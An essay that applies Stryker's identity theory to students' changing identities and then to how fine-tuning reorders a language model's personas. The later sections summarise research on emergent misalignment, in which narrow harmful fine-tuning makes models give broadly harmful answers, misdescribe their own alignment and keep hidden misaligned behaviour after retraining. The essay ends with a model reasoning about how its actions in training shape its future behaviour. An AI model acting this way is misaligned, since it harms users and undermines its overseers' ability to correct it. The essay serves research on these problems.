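Gaining a role seems to change an identity's importance more than losing one does. Being a parent becomes much more important to people after their first child, and the rise lasts, while retired people rate their professions about as highly as people who are still working. But this compares two different identities, and parenthood is an extreme case, because few other new roles take up so much of a person's day or are so hard to leave.

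The asymmetry is also less of a problem for Stryker than it first appears, because people can lose a role but keep the relationships that came with it. A new parent gains a child, and usually a set of other parents, within months. A retired nurse may still meet former colleagues for lunch decades later and talk about the ward. For a fair test, researchers would have to count the ties each person kept. Students who left science training programmes, for example, had no stronger ties to other science students than students who had never joined, so Stryker's prediction about loss applies to people like them but not to the nurse.

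Retired people can also keep thinking about their work, and a past role can remain a large part of someone's life story. A woman who taught chemistry for forty years would probably mention it when describing herself.

It would be hard to measure a retired chemistry teacher's old identity with the usual salience questions. If she tells everyone she meets that she used to teach chemistry, she scores high, even though she no longer has a class. Her score might reflect a new identity, "retired teacher", which has its own friends and habits. To find out whether the old one had faded, a researcher could ask how often she still does something a teacher would do, such as helping a neighbour's son with his homework when she could be in the garden.

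The clearest evidence that loss lowers salience therefore comes from Serpe and Stryker's first-year students, whose identities became less salient when they couldn't rebuild the relationships behind them. The students were about eighteen and had held most of those identities for no more than a few years. An identity held for forty years may fade much more slowly, or it may involve more friends.

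## Are the new relationships the cause of the change?

Stryker's causal claim is about what would have happened to the same person in other circumstances. Suppose a student joins the running club in October and has a highly salient runner identity by Christmas. On this claim, if the club had been full, her runner identity would have been less salient by then, even though she arrived just as keen on running. Researchers can't observe both outcomes for the same student, so they compare her with other students, who may differ from her in more than their social ties.

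### Students who go looking for ties

The most obvious rival explanation is selection, in which people whose identity is already salient look for relationships that fit it, so the salience leads to the relationships. Identity theorists expect some selection, and among the students Ethier and Deaux interviewed, those from more strongly Hispanic backgrounds did join more Hispanic activities.

Feelings can create a feedback loop between relationships and identity salience. Stryker proposed in 2004 that people who enjoy acting on an identity look for more relationships based on it, and these make the identity more salient. A student who dreads practice looks for fewer such relationships, and the identity becomes less salient. In both cases relationships affect salience but also result from it, and a simple comparison of club members with everyone else mixes the two effects.

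Controlling for earlier salience removes only the part of selection that the first questionnaire measured. If keen runners join the running club, a researcher can compare them with equally keen students who didn't join. But a student who answered in June may have spent July reading about marathons, so her June score may understate how keen she was when she joined.

Even a small amount of noise in the questionnaire can cause trouble. Suppose that ties have no effect at all on salience, and that the true salience of each student's runner identity never changes. Salient runners find more running friends, so ties have a correlation of 0.5 with true salience. The salience questions have a reliability of 0.7, which means that 30% of the variation in scores is noise. A researcher who predicts later salience from earlier salience and ties would then find a standardised effect of ties of

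$$c = \frac{0.5\sqrt{0.7}\,(1-0.7)}{1-0.5^2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.15.$$

This is about as large as the effect of ties in the science-programme panel. It appears because a student's ties contain information about her true salience that her noisy first score lacks. Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring salience with more questions, or by estimating the noise and correcting for it.

Some evidence suggests that selection doesn't fully explain the change. In *Familiar Faces and New Connections*, Morris (2025) surveyed 143 first-year students at the University of Georgia four to eight weeks after they arrived. Students who had done more extracurricular activities before college didn't form significantly more new ties. But Morris counted ties of every kind, and a keen violinist might make as many friends as anyone else but meet more of them in the orchestra.

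Serpe and Stryker's study of first-semester students is slightly better evidence, because some identities became less salient when students couldn't rebuild the relationships that supported them. If selection alone explained the change, students with salient identities would have found the relationships they wanted. But some students who didn't find a new team, for example, may not have looked very hard, perhaps because they were already losing interest.

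The best test would use relationships assigned at random. Some colleges assign first-year roommates more or less at random, so a researcher could compare students assigned a roommate who rows with students assigned one who dislikes rowing. None of the salience panels used random assignment.

### Lasting differences that look like change

The standard cross-lagged model has another problem that would remain even if students never chose their ties. Two hypothetical students, Nina and Owen, answer the same questions three times.

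| | Running ties at every wave | Salience, wave 1 | Salience, wave 2 | Salience, wave 3 | Average salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Owen | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Nina is outgoing and Owen is reserved, so Nina has more friends of every sort and talks about herself more readily. Their ties never change and have no effect on their salience scores, which fluctuate around each student's usual level. At the first wave, Nina happened to score below her usual level and Owen above his.

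Two students both started at 6, although their usual levels had differed all along. By the next wave, both had moved back past their usual levels, and the student with six more ties scored four points higher. A researcher using the standard model would see two students with the same starting score, so the ties would seem to have raised salience.

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, used simulations to show that stable differences between people can produce spurious results of this kind. The model can also get the direction of influence wrong. Suppose that commitment and salience don't affect each other, but a lasting trait such as sociability accounts for 80% of the variation in commitment scores and 40% of the variation in salience scores, and the rest is noise. The cross-lagged panel model would still give an effect of 0.50 from commitment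 to later salience and only 0.17 in the other direction.

Students can probably report how often they see their teammates more consistently than they can guess what they would tell a stranger. If so, Serpe's 1987 finding that commitment had the larger effect could partly reflect how reliably the questions measured each variable. His conclusion may still be right, but a larger coefficient is weak evidence about which variable leads.

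The usual remedy is the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which separates each person's lasting level from her ups and downs around it. For student $i$ at wave $t$, it divides salience and commitment like this:

$$S_{it} = m_t + T_i + s_{it}, \qquad C_{it} = n_t + K_i + k_{it}$$

Here $m_t$ and $n_t$ are the averages for everyone at that wave, $T_i$ and $K_i$ are the student's lasting distances from those averages, and $s_{it}$ and $k_{it}$ are what is left over. The researcher then estimates the cross-lagged effect from the leftovers alone:

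$$s_{i,t+1} = b\,s_{it} + c\,k_{it} + e_{i,t+1}$$

The coefficient $c$ now describes what happens after a student has more ties than usual *for her*. Nina always has eight ties, so her $k$ is always zero and her ties can't account for her rise.

The model needs at least three waves, which rules out some panels. Serpe's panel and the science-programme panel both measured salience three times, but their main analyses came out before 2015, and the science panel measured commitment only once. No salience panel seems to have used the model since. This matters because adults' ratings of how important children are to them suggest that each person has a lasting level, and the same may well be true of salience.

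The choice of model can change the answer. *Direction of associations between personality traits and educational identity processes* applied both models to four yearly waves of data from 618 Japanese adolescents, who were 13 at the start. In the standard model, rethinking their educational commitments predicted changes in neuroticism and conscientiousness. In the random-intercept model, the link that stood out was between commitment and agreeableness, and it ran in both directions. (Commitment here means being settled on an educational path, which is different from Stryker's meaning.)

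The random-intercept model is not necessarily the correct one, though. Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, notes that defenders of the standard model think many psychological theories are about longer-lasting differences between people. Stryker's theory is arguably one of them. If a student's runner identity is so salient because she has had a dozen close running friends since she was ten, the random-intercept model will treat both the number of friends and the salience as part of her lasting levels, and so discard the effect Stryker had in mind.

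*Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* rejects these defences. In *Can Cross-Lagged Panel Modeling Be Relied on to Establish Cross-Lagged Effects?*, Muthén and Asparouhov question both models because variables may also affect each other within a single wave. That seems likely at college, where a student could join a team and start telling people about it in the same week.

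A mixture of approaches is probably best for studying a transition. Most students form an unusual number of new ties when they move, and the time of the move is known. A researcher with several survey waves from before the move could therefore estimate each student's earlier level of identity salience and measure how far the student departs from it. The random-intercept model can do part of this, but if the panel starts in October, the model would count much of the change as part of the student's "lasting" level.

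### Seeing yourself as others see you

Relationships might change the self in ways that don't depend on how many ties a person has or how close they are. In Burke's identity control theory, a person compares her standard for an identity, such as her idea of what it means to be a student, with how she thinks other people see her. She feels good when the two match, and tries to correct a mismatch because it feels bad.

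Suppose she considers herself hard-working but suspects that her flatmates think she is lazy. She may start studying in the kitchen, where they can see her. If they still seem to think she is lazy after several months, her standard will slowly move towards theirs. Burke and Cast found a similarly gradual change in newlyweds who had a first child. Over a year, husbands came to see themselves as somewhat more masculine and wives as somewhat more feminine.

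The theory predicts that people will feel bad even when others think too well of them. Laboratory experiments have given mixed results. Stets and Serpe describe studies in which a "manager" gave participants more points for their work than they expected, and the participants were pleased. They may not have cared much about a worker identity they had held for less than an afternoon. Another experiment, which gave people a chance to cheat on a test, fits the theory better. Participants were more likely to report feeling bad if they thought others saw them as either less or more moral than their own standard.

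*Identity Change*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Riverside, tested the theory on a much larger scale. It followed 1,514 undergraduates at a large western university during the 2008–09 academic year, using online surveys about their gender, ethnic and student identities. The meanings students attached to these identities shifted toward how they thought others saw them.

This supports a social influence on identity, but it is only indirect evidence about salience. A student could come to see herself as lazy instead of hard-working and still be just as likely to mention that she is a student. Connecting social influence to salience would require something like Stryker's loop, in which a student whom nobody at college sees as a runner feels bad about running, sees less of other runners, and mentions running less.

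Relying on what students *think* others believe also creates a problem. McNulty and Swann discuss the objection that people may project their own self-views onto others. If a student has begun to think of herself as clever, she may assume that her roommate has noticed. What she thinks her roommate believes would then predict her later self-view, even if the roommate had no opinion about it. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by giving people evaluations that don't depend on their self-views, and these evaluations can change how people describe themselves. But critics replied that participants may have changed their answers because the experimenter was present.

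Asking the roommate what they think of the student would help. Stets and Serpe point out that some researchers have collected other people's actual opinions in this way, though people don't always tell each other what they think, and a student may ignore those opinions even when they hear them.

### Importance may come first

The relationship between ties and salience also depends on prominence, or how important a person says the identity is to her. In 2014 Brenner, Serpe and Stryker tested whether prominence or salience comes first, using three waves of data on science students at 48 universities. Their results strongly supported the view that prominence comes first. Students seem to start caring about being a scientist before they become readier to bring it up.

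We can't tell from this alone whether relationships matter. According to Stets and Serpe, an identity becomes more prominent when other people support it, when the person is committed to it and when it is rewarding. The first two involve relationships, so relationships might raise prominence, which then raises salience. But a student can find microscope work rewarding without making any friends in the laboratory. Being a scientist would become more important to her, and she might then talk about it more and look for other scientists.

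If prominence produced both a student's new ties and her more salient identity, researchers who measured only ties and salience in a panel could easily conclude that the ties had made the identity more salient. A better test would measure all three at every wave, ideally starting before the student first worked in a laboratory.

The order may also differ between identities. Waldron's business students had practical reasons to present themselves as future professionals before they cared much about being professionals. Research on environmental identity hasn't settled the direction either. *How Often Do You Think About Your Relationship With Nature?* found that people with a stronger environmental identity also thought about it more often, but noted that repeatedly activating an identity might strengthen it. Brenner, Serpe and Stryker allowed that the strength of the ordering could vary across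 identities. Science students have already chosen a subject, which is a good reason to expect importance to come first among them.

### Deciding to be someone else

Some students arrive at college determined to change. Kiecolt and Mabry (2000) studied deliberate self-change among college students, and personality psychologists have since asked how common the wish to change is. Hudson and colleagues (2018) report that, on standard questionnaires, about 85–95% of people say they would like to be more extraverted, and similar shares say they would like to be more agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable or open to experience.

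*Personality Change*, a textbook chapter, cites a survey of more than 15,000 college-age people in over 60 countries. Overall, 61% said they were trying to change some aspect of their personality, compared with about half in the United States.

Personality traits aren't role identities, but deliberate change seriously complicates any study of salience. If a student decides in August to be a musician at college, she may join an orchestra in September and introduce herself as a violinist all autumn. Her decision would explain both her new relationships and how she introduces herself. A June questionnaire about salience would not detect it, though a question about her plans for the autumn might.

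The orchestra may still have mattered despite her decision, because she might have given up by October without it. Erica Baranski and her colleagues studied about 500 adults and 360 students to find out whether people can change their personalities because they want to. It "may not be easy to do alone", according to the headline of the University of Arizona's *Want to Change Your Personality?*. If identities work the same way, a decision may start the change and relationships may keep it going. Researchers could test this by comparing equally determined students who did and didn't get into the orchestra.

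### Phone calls and lists of friends

Most of the evidence on ties and salience comes from people reporting both in the same questionnaire. A student in a cheerful mood may exaggerate both how close she is to her teammates and how readily she would mention running. Phone records avoid this bias because her mood doesn't affect how her calls are recorded.

Saramäki, Leicht and colleagues (2012), in *The persistence of social signatures in human communication*, combined 18 months of call records with surveys of 24 people leaving school, 18 of whom went to university. In the six months after school, new contacts made up 41% of each person's 20 most-called people and 29% of the top five. In the next six months, those shares fell to 21% and 12%, so most of the reshuffling happened soon after the move.

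How people spread their calls among their contacts changed much less. Someone who made a quarter of her calls to one person before leaving school tended to do the same afterwards, though not always to the same person. Each participant's pattern was closer to their own earlier pattern than to those of about 82% of the other participants.

This persistence complicates the causal question in two ways. People seem to have limited attention, so a new tie often partly replaces an old one, which makes it hard to separate the effect of gaining ties from that of losing them. People also differ in lasting ways in how they manage their relationships, the sort of difference that caused the trouble with Nina and Owen.

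Kempnich (2020), in *Social Networks in Transition*, gives a fuller picture for one Oxford college. In the month before they moved, 90 students listed everyone they had a meaningful relationship with. They updated the list after each of their first three terms, and none dropped out of the study that year. The closest circle in the table contains the people a student rated 9 or 10 out of 10 for emotional closeness.

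| Average number of people | Before the move | After term 1 | After term 2 | After term 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 17.0 | 16.8 | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| Friends from home | 30.1 | 28.6 | 23.7 | 22.0 |
| Friends made at university | 0 | 27.5 | 35.1 | 37.9 |
| Closest circle: friends from home | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Closest circle: friends made at university | 0 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

New ties formed much faster than old ones disappeared. By the end of the first eight-week term, students had nearly three quarters of the university friends they would have at the end of the year. They had lost only about 5% of their friends from home by then, and 27% by the summer. Students' closest circle stayed at about five people, but friends from home had already begun to leave it in the first term.

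If ties drive salience, the student identity should rise in the autumn, while identities that depend on friends from home might fade over the whole year. But a friend can stay on a student's list long after the two have stopped doing anything together. On average, about 23 of the people on a student's list lived in the same home or city as the student before the move, and only about five did afterwards. A runner might still count her old teammates as friends in March, even though she stopped running with them in September. So interactional commitment could fall at once while affective commitment lasts for months, and a study that measured both could show which one salience follows.

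Each questionnaire showed students the names they had given before, and a name stayed unless the student removed it, which probably made old friendships look more durable. These students also all lived on the college site, which made it unusually easy to make friends. The phone study, by contrast, can miss new friendships, because students don't need to ring someone who lives across the corridor. Its sample was also tiny. Kempnich points out that an earlier analysis of the same project included only 11 people who had both gone to university and left their home town.

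Neither study measured salience. They show that relationships, the supposed cause, change quickly and at the right time. Stryker's explanation requires this, but it would be just as true if salience depended on something else.

### How quickly does salience follow?

If ties do affect salience, the apparent size of the effect depends on when researchers ask. Suppose that both salience and commitment carry over from one week to the next with a coefficient of 0.965, and that an extra standard deviation of commitment raises the next week's salience by 0.013 standard deviations. After $n$ weeks, the cross-lagged effect is

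$$c_n = n \times 0.013 \times 0.965^{\,n-1}.$$

| Time between waves | Cross-lagged effect |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.01 |
| 6 weeks | 0.07 |
| 26 weeks | 0.14 |
| 1 year | 0.11 |
| 2 years | 0.03 |

These invented numbers describe a single process, but the estimated effect would be half as large in a panel with waves six weeks apart as in one with waves six months apart. A two-year panel might show no effect. So two studies can produce different estimates of how much ties matter just because one team had the money for more frequent surveys, and coefficients from Serpe's first-semester panel aren't directly comparable with those from the science programmes.

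How quickly salience changes is mostly unknown. In research on environmental identity, both the identity's strength and how often people thought about it were fairly stable over several weeks, but those people weren't going through a transition. Salience can fall within a single semester, as it did among the students Serpe and Stryker studied. Identity theorists expect the meanings of an identity to change more slowly than that.

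Few panels can narrow down the cause, because most have between two and four waves and rarely one from before the move. Cassidy and Trew's study in Northern Ireland spans the transition to university, but two waves are too few to distinguish a sudden drop in September from a slow decline over the year. The Swedish school leavers' sense of ethnic belonging fell in the first six months and then levelled off, so a sudden drop is a real possibility. Kempnich's students made many friends in eight weeks, so a salience panel would probably need one or two waves in the summer and several more before Christmas to catch such a drop.

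## Does fine-tuning reorder a language model's personas as a transition reorders identities?

Before anyone can apply Stryker's theory to a language model, they have to translate its terms. Salience is the easier one, because it was a probability to begin with. For a model, the salience of a persona can be the probability that the model enacts it, averaged over many prompts (the questions and instructions people give it):

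$$p_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(k \mid x_i)$$

Here $k$ is the persona and $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the prompts. Ranking personas by $p_k$ gives something like a salience hierarchy. The ranking depends on the choice of prompts, much as a person's score depends on which listeners the questionnaire mentions.

Commitment is much harder to apply to a model, which has no teammates to lose. The nearest counterpart is probably whatever in its training rewards a persona. This is clearest in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks and training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored well. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and tracked patterns in its internal activity. Patterns that initially accompanied correct answers tended to grow stronger and those that accompanied incorrect answers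 to weaken, though the size of the change varied.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of change. If a behaviour appears in a fraction $\pi$ of the model's attempts and has an average advantage $\bar{A}$ in reward, then each batch of training raises its weight, on a logarithmic scale, by

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A},$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant. If two behaviours have the same advantage but one appears in 20% of attempts and the other in 1%, the first gains 20 times as much per batch. A behaviour that never appears gains nothing. Beam's developers predicted changes in behaviour more accurately from earlier prevalence and reward advantage together than from prevalence alone. This is reminiscent of the panel equation, in which later salience depends on earlier salience and on commitment. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of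 RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

The analogy between fine-tuning and a life transition fails in at least one important way. A student's identity as a runner may fade if she stops seeing her team, but a model's weights don't change after training stops, so a persona needs no further support until someone trains the model again.

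It is also unclear whose hierarchy this would be. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses which entity in a language model, if any, we should count as a mind. Its strongest candidates are the model as it runs in a single conversation and two alternatives defined partly by persona. One model can hold thousands of conversations at once. If a fifth of them feature a hostile character, $p_k$ is 0.2. But that may be more like a population in which a fifth of people are hostile than like one person who is hostile a fifth of the time.

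No published study appears to have tested identity theory on a language model. The closest is probably *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), which instead uses expectation states theory, a sociological account of why some members of a task group gain more influence than others. The evidence below comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

The human findings suggest three predictions about fine-tuning. Ethier and Deaux's students kept an old identity by finding new supports for it, while a new science identity needed relationships that many students didn't have yet. So training should increase the prominence of a persona the model can already enact before it builds a new one. Students mostly kept their places relative to one another over a semester, so the change should be partial. First-year students' identities became less salient when the students couldn't rebuild the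 relationships that supported them, so a persona should become less prominent when training no longer favours it.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe an idea close to the first of these predictions in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on the research blog of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They credit earlier writers with the basic idea. A model first learns to predict text from sources such as books and web forums. To predict what a character in a story will say next, it has to represent what that character is like, so it learns to simulate a huge range of characters. Later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, the helpful persona that users normally talk to.

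On this account, every training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If training rewards the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, what sort of character would give that answer? Bayes' rule is the natural way to write this down:

$$P(k \mid x, y) \propto P(k)\,P(y \mid x, k)$$

Suppose training rewards a model for slipping security flaws into code when the user wanted safe code. All the numbers in this table are invented.

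| Character | Probability before training | Chance of writing the flaw | Probability after one example | Probability after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent assistant | 97% | 1% | 62% | 5% |
| Careless programmer | 2% | 10% | 13% | 11% |
| Malicious programmer | 1% | 40% | 25% | 84% |

The example strengthens the malicious programmer most, along with that character's other traits, such as a readiness to give dangerous advice about medicine or money. If the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps for a security class, all three characters would have written it, so the example wouldn't have favoured any of them. Marks and colleagues use this to explain inoculation prompting, in which developers keep the model from becoming broadly harmful by adding such a request to the training prompts.

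The account leaves some doubt about whether fine-tuning has made a villain more salient and the Assistant less so, or has turned the Assistant itself into a nastier character. Identity theorists would call the first a change in salience and the second a change in an identity's meaning. Marks and colleagues mostly describe the second, though they explain it by what the model has learned about villains.

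Their evidence includes the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how strongly it enacts the Assistant. This direction exists before any assistant training. They warn, though, that researchers may find inherited patterns like this one easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look too favourable. They are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour personas can explain.

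### Which personas does harmful training bring forward?

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) describes the experiment behind the insecure-code example. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data.

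Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched the internals of four models for the personas involved. They fine-tuned some copies of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and others on good advice about the same subjects. They then asked each copy eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of answers were misaligned after training on harmful advice, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice.

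The researchers compared the copies' internal activity using sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into many thousands of features that people can often interpret. Features for sarcasm, manipulation, roleplay and requests to ignore the model's rules had become more active, while features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant had become less active. A reordering of personas should produce roughly this pattern, although most of the features that changed most had no obvious connection with personas or harm.

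The researchers also tested whether these features affect behaviour, by strengthening or weakening one at a time while the model wrote its answers. In the largest model, strengthening a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of a well-behaved copy's answers misaligned, a higher rate than harmful fine-tuning had produced. Weakening the right feature in a misaligned copy could bring the rate down to about 1%. When the researchers picked features at random from those that had shifted most, changing them almost never had an effect.

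However, the features that shifted most were not the ones that affected behaviour most, and only a fifth of the features the researchers selected by hand could induce misalignment. Which features rose is therefore a poor guide to which ones caused the harm. Researchers face the same problem when they try to infer causes from a student panel.

Nadaf tested more directly whether the relevant structure exists before the harmful training. The model Qwen2.5-14B processed the same answers twice, once when told the speaker was reckless and once when told the speaker was careful. Because the wording was identical, any difference in the model's activity had to come from the change in speaker. Across four unrelated subjects, these differences lay largely along the same few directions.

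Removing those directions throughout harmful fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to a model with no harmful training caused it to give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is good evidence that an existing structure is involved, at least in that one model. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so part of the result may be a failure to learn. Nadaf found the structure in a model that had already been through assistant training, so we can't tell whether the structure came from characters in books and web pages.

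Another of Nadaf's results is awkward for the persona selection model. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned. After training on the same code framed as educational, the figure was 4.5% to 8.0%, when it should have been lower. (The expected difference did appear in the very first step of training, but it was small.)

The first prediction holds up reasonably well, since harmful training strengthens things a model could already do. But none of these experiments followed the formation of a completely new persona, so they can't show that existing personas rise before new ones form. The Beam formula gives a reason to expect this order, because reinforcement learning can't reward a behaviour that never occurs.

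### How far does the change spread?

A persona that appeared only in answers about the subject of the training data would not be very salient. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far a trained persona spreads. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and counted such answers on that subject and on others. Across models and training settings, the two rates followed nearly the same line:

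$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into standard deviations of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope $\beta$ measures how strongly changes on the trained subject carry over to another subject. With invented values of −0.7 for $\alpha$ and 0.6 for $\beta$, the rates would be as follows.

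| Unsafe answers on the trained subject | Unsafe answers on another subject |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 76% |

For models trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, the line explained 97% of the variation. It predicted unsafe answers less well for a model the researchers had left out of the fit, where the median figure was 67%.

A model trained to flatter people who asked about legal matters flattered people who asked about nearly everything else at about the same rate, which makes sycophancy a highly salient persona. The unsafe persona spread less, and less still when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers of a model. For medical advice and do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.37 when they trained the last three layers and 0.63 when they trained the first three.

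The unsafe results fit the prediction of partial change. Even for the most affected model in Vetter and colleagues' experiment, about 60% of answers were coherent and not misaligned. If the Assistant persona gave those answers, it still ranked first. The misalignment rate also depends on the questions. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of attempts at eight selected questions, but only 6% across a set of 48.

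The partial change is slightly surprising if models update on evidence as the persona selection model suggests. In the table of invented characters, two examples reduced the competent assistant's probability to 5%, and 6,000 would reduce it to almost zero. Training may be a much less efficient way to learn than Bayes' rule. Or most of the evidence may support a character missing from the table, an otherwise decent assistant who writes bad code.

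Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the idea of an evil persona is misleading here. Before any harmful training, they used the model's internal representations to measure how similar 822 prompts were to the training data. After training, prompts further from the data drew less harmful answers, with an average correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead instructed models to act evil, the average correlation was only −0.08. They reason that a model that had switched to a generally evil character should behave like the models instructed to act evil.

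The correlation of −0.73 overstates how good a predictor distance is, because it was calculated between averages of up to 20 prompts each, at the layer where the correlation was strongest. The correlations behind the average of −0.08 vary widely. In one of the four models that Li and colleagues compared, the instruction to be evil produced a correlation of −0.66, practically the same as the −0.65 from fine-tuning.

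I still expect the fading with distance to be real, because it appeared in all 12 combinations, and it is evidence against a complete switch of character.

It is weaker evidence against the idea that a persona has become more probable overall, since a persona can be more likely in some situations than in others. A woman who has just joined a running club is more likely to mention it in a conversation about knees than in one about mortgages. The effect of the training data's format is harder to explain in terms of character. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by about half on average.

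### Changes that a ranking would miss

Stryker's theory is about the order of a person's identities and mostly takes the identities themselves for granted. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to play characters. They distinguish this collapse from reweighting, in which the Assistant moves towards a darker character but the model can still play the others as well as before.

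Four models played 100 characters and answered 30 questions about moral values, ten times each. Training on insecure code made the answers more extreme. For GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after insecure code and to 48% after secure code. Each character's repeated answers to the same question also became less consistent. Consistency fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code. It is measured as one divided by the typical spread of repeated answers, so the spread grew to roughly four times its original size after insecure code and two and a half times after secure code. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from fine-tuning of any kind.

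"Collapse" may be a little strong for the questionnaire results, because the characters' average answers moved further apart, even though the model played them more crudely and less reliably. There is better evidence for collapse inside one of the models, where the patterns for different characters varied along fewer directions after insecure training, but that finding rests on a single training run for each condition. The models showed no detectable loss of general knowledge, so fine-tuning hadn't simply broken them. The student panels include no comparable measure of how well first-year students filled a role such as athlete.

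The persona that fine-tuning brings out may not be consistent either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice chose the misaligned description in at least 96% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, or on bad security or legal advice, chose the aligned description every time.

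Yet with ten attempts at each question, these last three versions gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of 350 questions respectively. (Ten attempts make the figures look dramatic. A model that answered harmfully a quarter of the time would do so at least once in ten attempts on 94% of questions.)

For half of these datasets, the model's own answer would have pointed to the wrong persona, which is a reason not to measure a persona's salience by self-report, as researchers do with people. A malicious character might well lie about being malicious, but if we accept that explanation, almost any answer would fit the persona account. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that some training data strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without much affecting how the model describes itself, and preliminary evidence from the model's internal activity supports this.

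The training method also matters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added weights. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-32B on covertly insecure code caused broad misalignment with LoRA but hardly any when training could change all the weights.

This isn't a general rule. Costa and Vicente fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-4.1 on insecure code, and its alignment score fell from 93 to 42 out of 100. For unsafe advice, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar slopes. Even so, the result is a problem for a simple version of the persona selection model, because the same examples are the same evidence about the Assistant's character whichever weights training can change.

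### Retraining

A persona doesn't fade by itself when harmful training ends, so the closest equivalent to withdrawing its support is to train the model on data that favour a different persona. This is a stronger intervention than what happened to the students who left science programmes, because they lost a source of support but didn't gain an opposing one.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) covers 144 combinations of harmful and corrective training data in each of three models. On ordinary tests, misalignment was low after most kinds of corrective training, whether or not the corrective data were related to the harmful data.

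*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows why a low rate of misaligned answers on ordinary tests may not mean that a harmful persona is gone. In the study, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when an instruction made the prompts resemble the original coding data, it gave misaligned answers to two of the eight. The harmful persona had become much less probable on average but remained available in the setting where the model had learned it. Similarly, a student who never talks about running at college might start again when she sees her old team at Christmas.

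The apparent speed of recovery may also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective training, and found that rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in response length. Some of what looks like a change of character may therefore be a change in how much the model writes.

If training simply moved personas up and down a ranking, reversing the training should return them to where they started. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) tested something close to this by alternating harmful and corrective training on Llama 3.1 for five rounds. The most effective corrective data were the harmful data with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, but even these didn't undo the harmful training exactly. In each round, harmful training left the model a little less unsafe than it had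 in the previous round, and corrective training left it a little more unsafe, until the scores settled. With another corrective dataset, corrective training lowered the unsafety score from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round, but in later rounds it barely moved the score from about 0.77.

How the corrective examples present the speaker may also matter. Weckauff and colleagues gave harmful models a second round of training on 600 examples in which the assistant discussed its own consciousness. The models gave harmful answers less often, whether the assistant in the examples claimed to be conscious or denied it. Both sets of examples explicitly present the speaker as an AI system reflecting on its own nature, which may have strengthened the ordinary Assistant persona. Extra training alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because 600 examples about self-awareness didn't have the same effect.

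The third prediction is therefore about half right. A harmful persona recedes when training favours another, but it can leave behind something that standard tests don't detect. Nearly all this evidence comes from models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and it isn't obvious whether stronger models would be easier or harder to retrain.

### When a model considers its own training

A keen runner may look for a team to join, and the persona a model enacts could similarly affect which of its behaviours training rewards. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found signs of this while reviewing transcripts for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that a misaligned action now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. Sometimes it considered what kind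 of agent it wanted to be in future situations.

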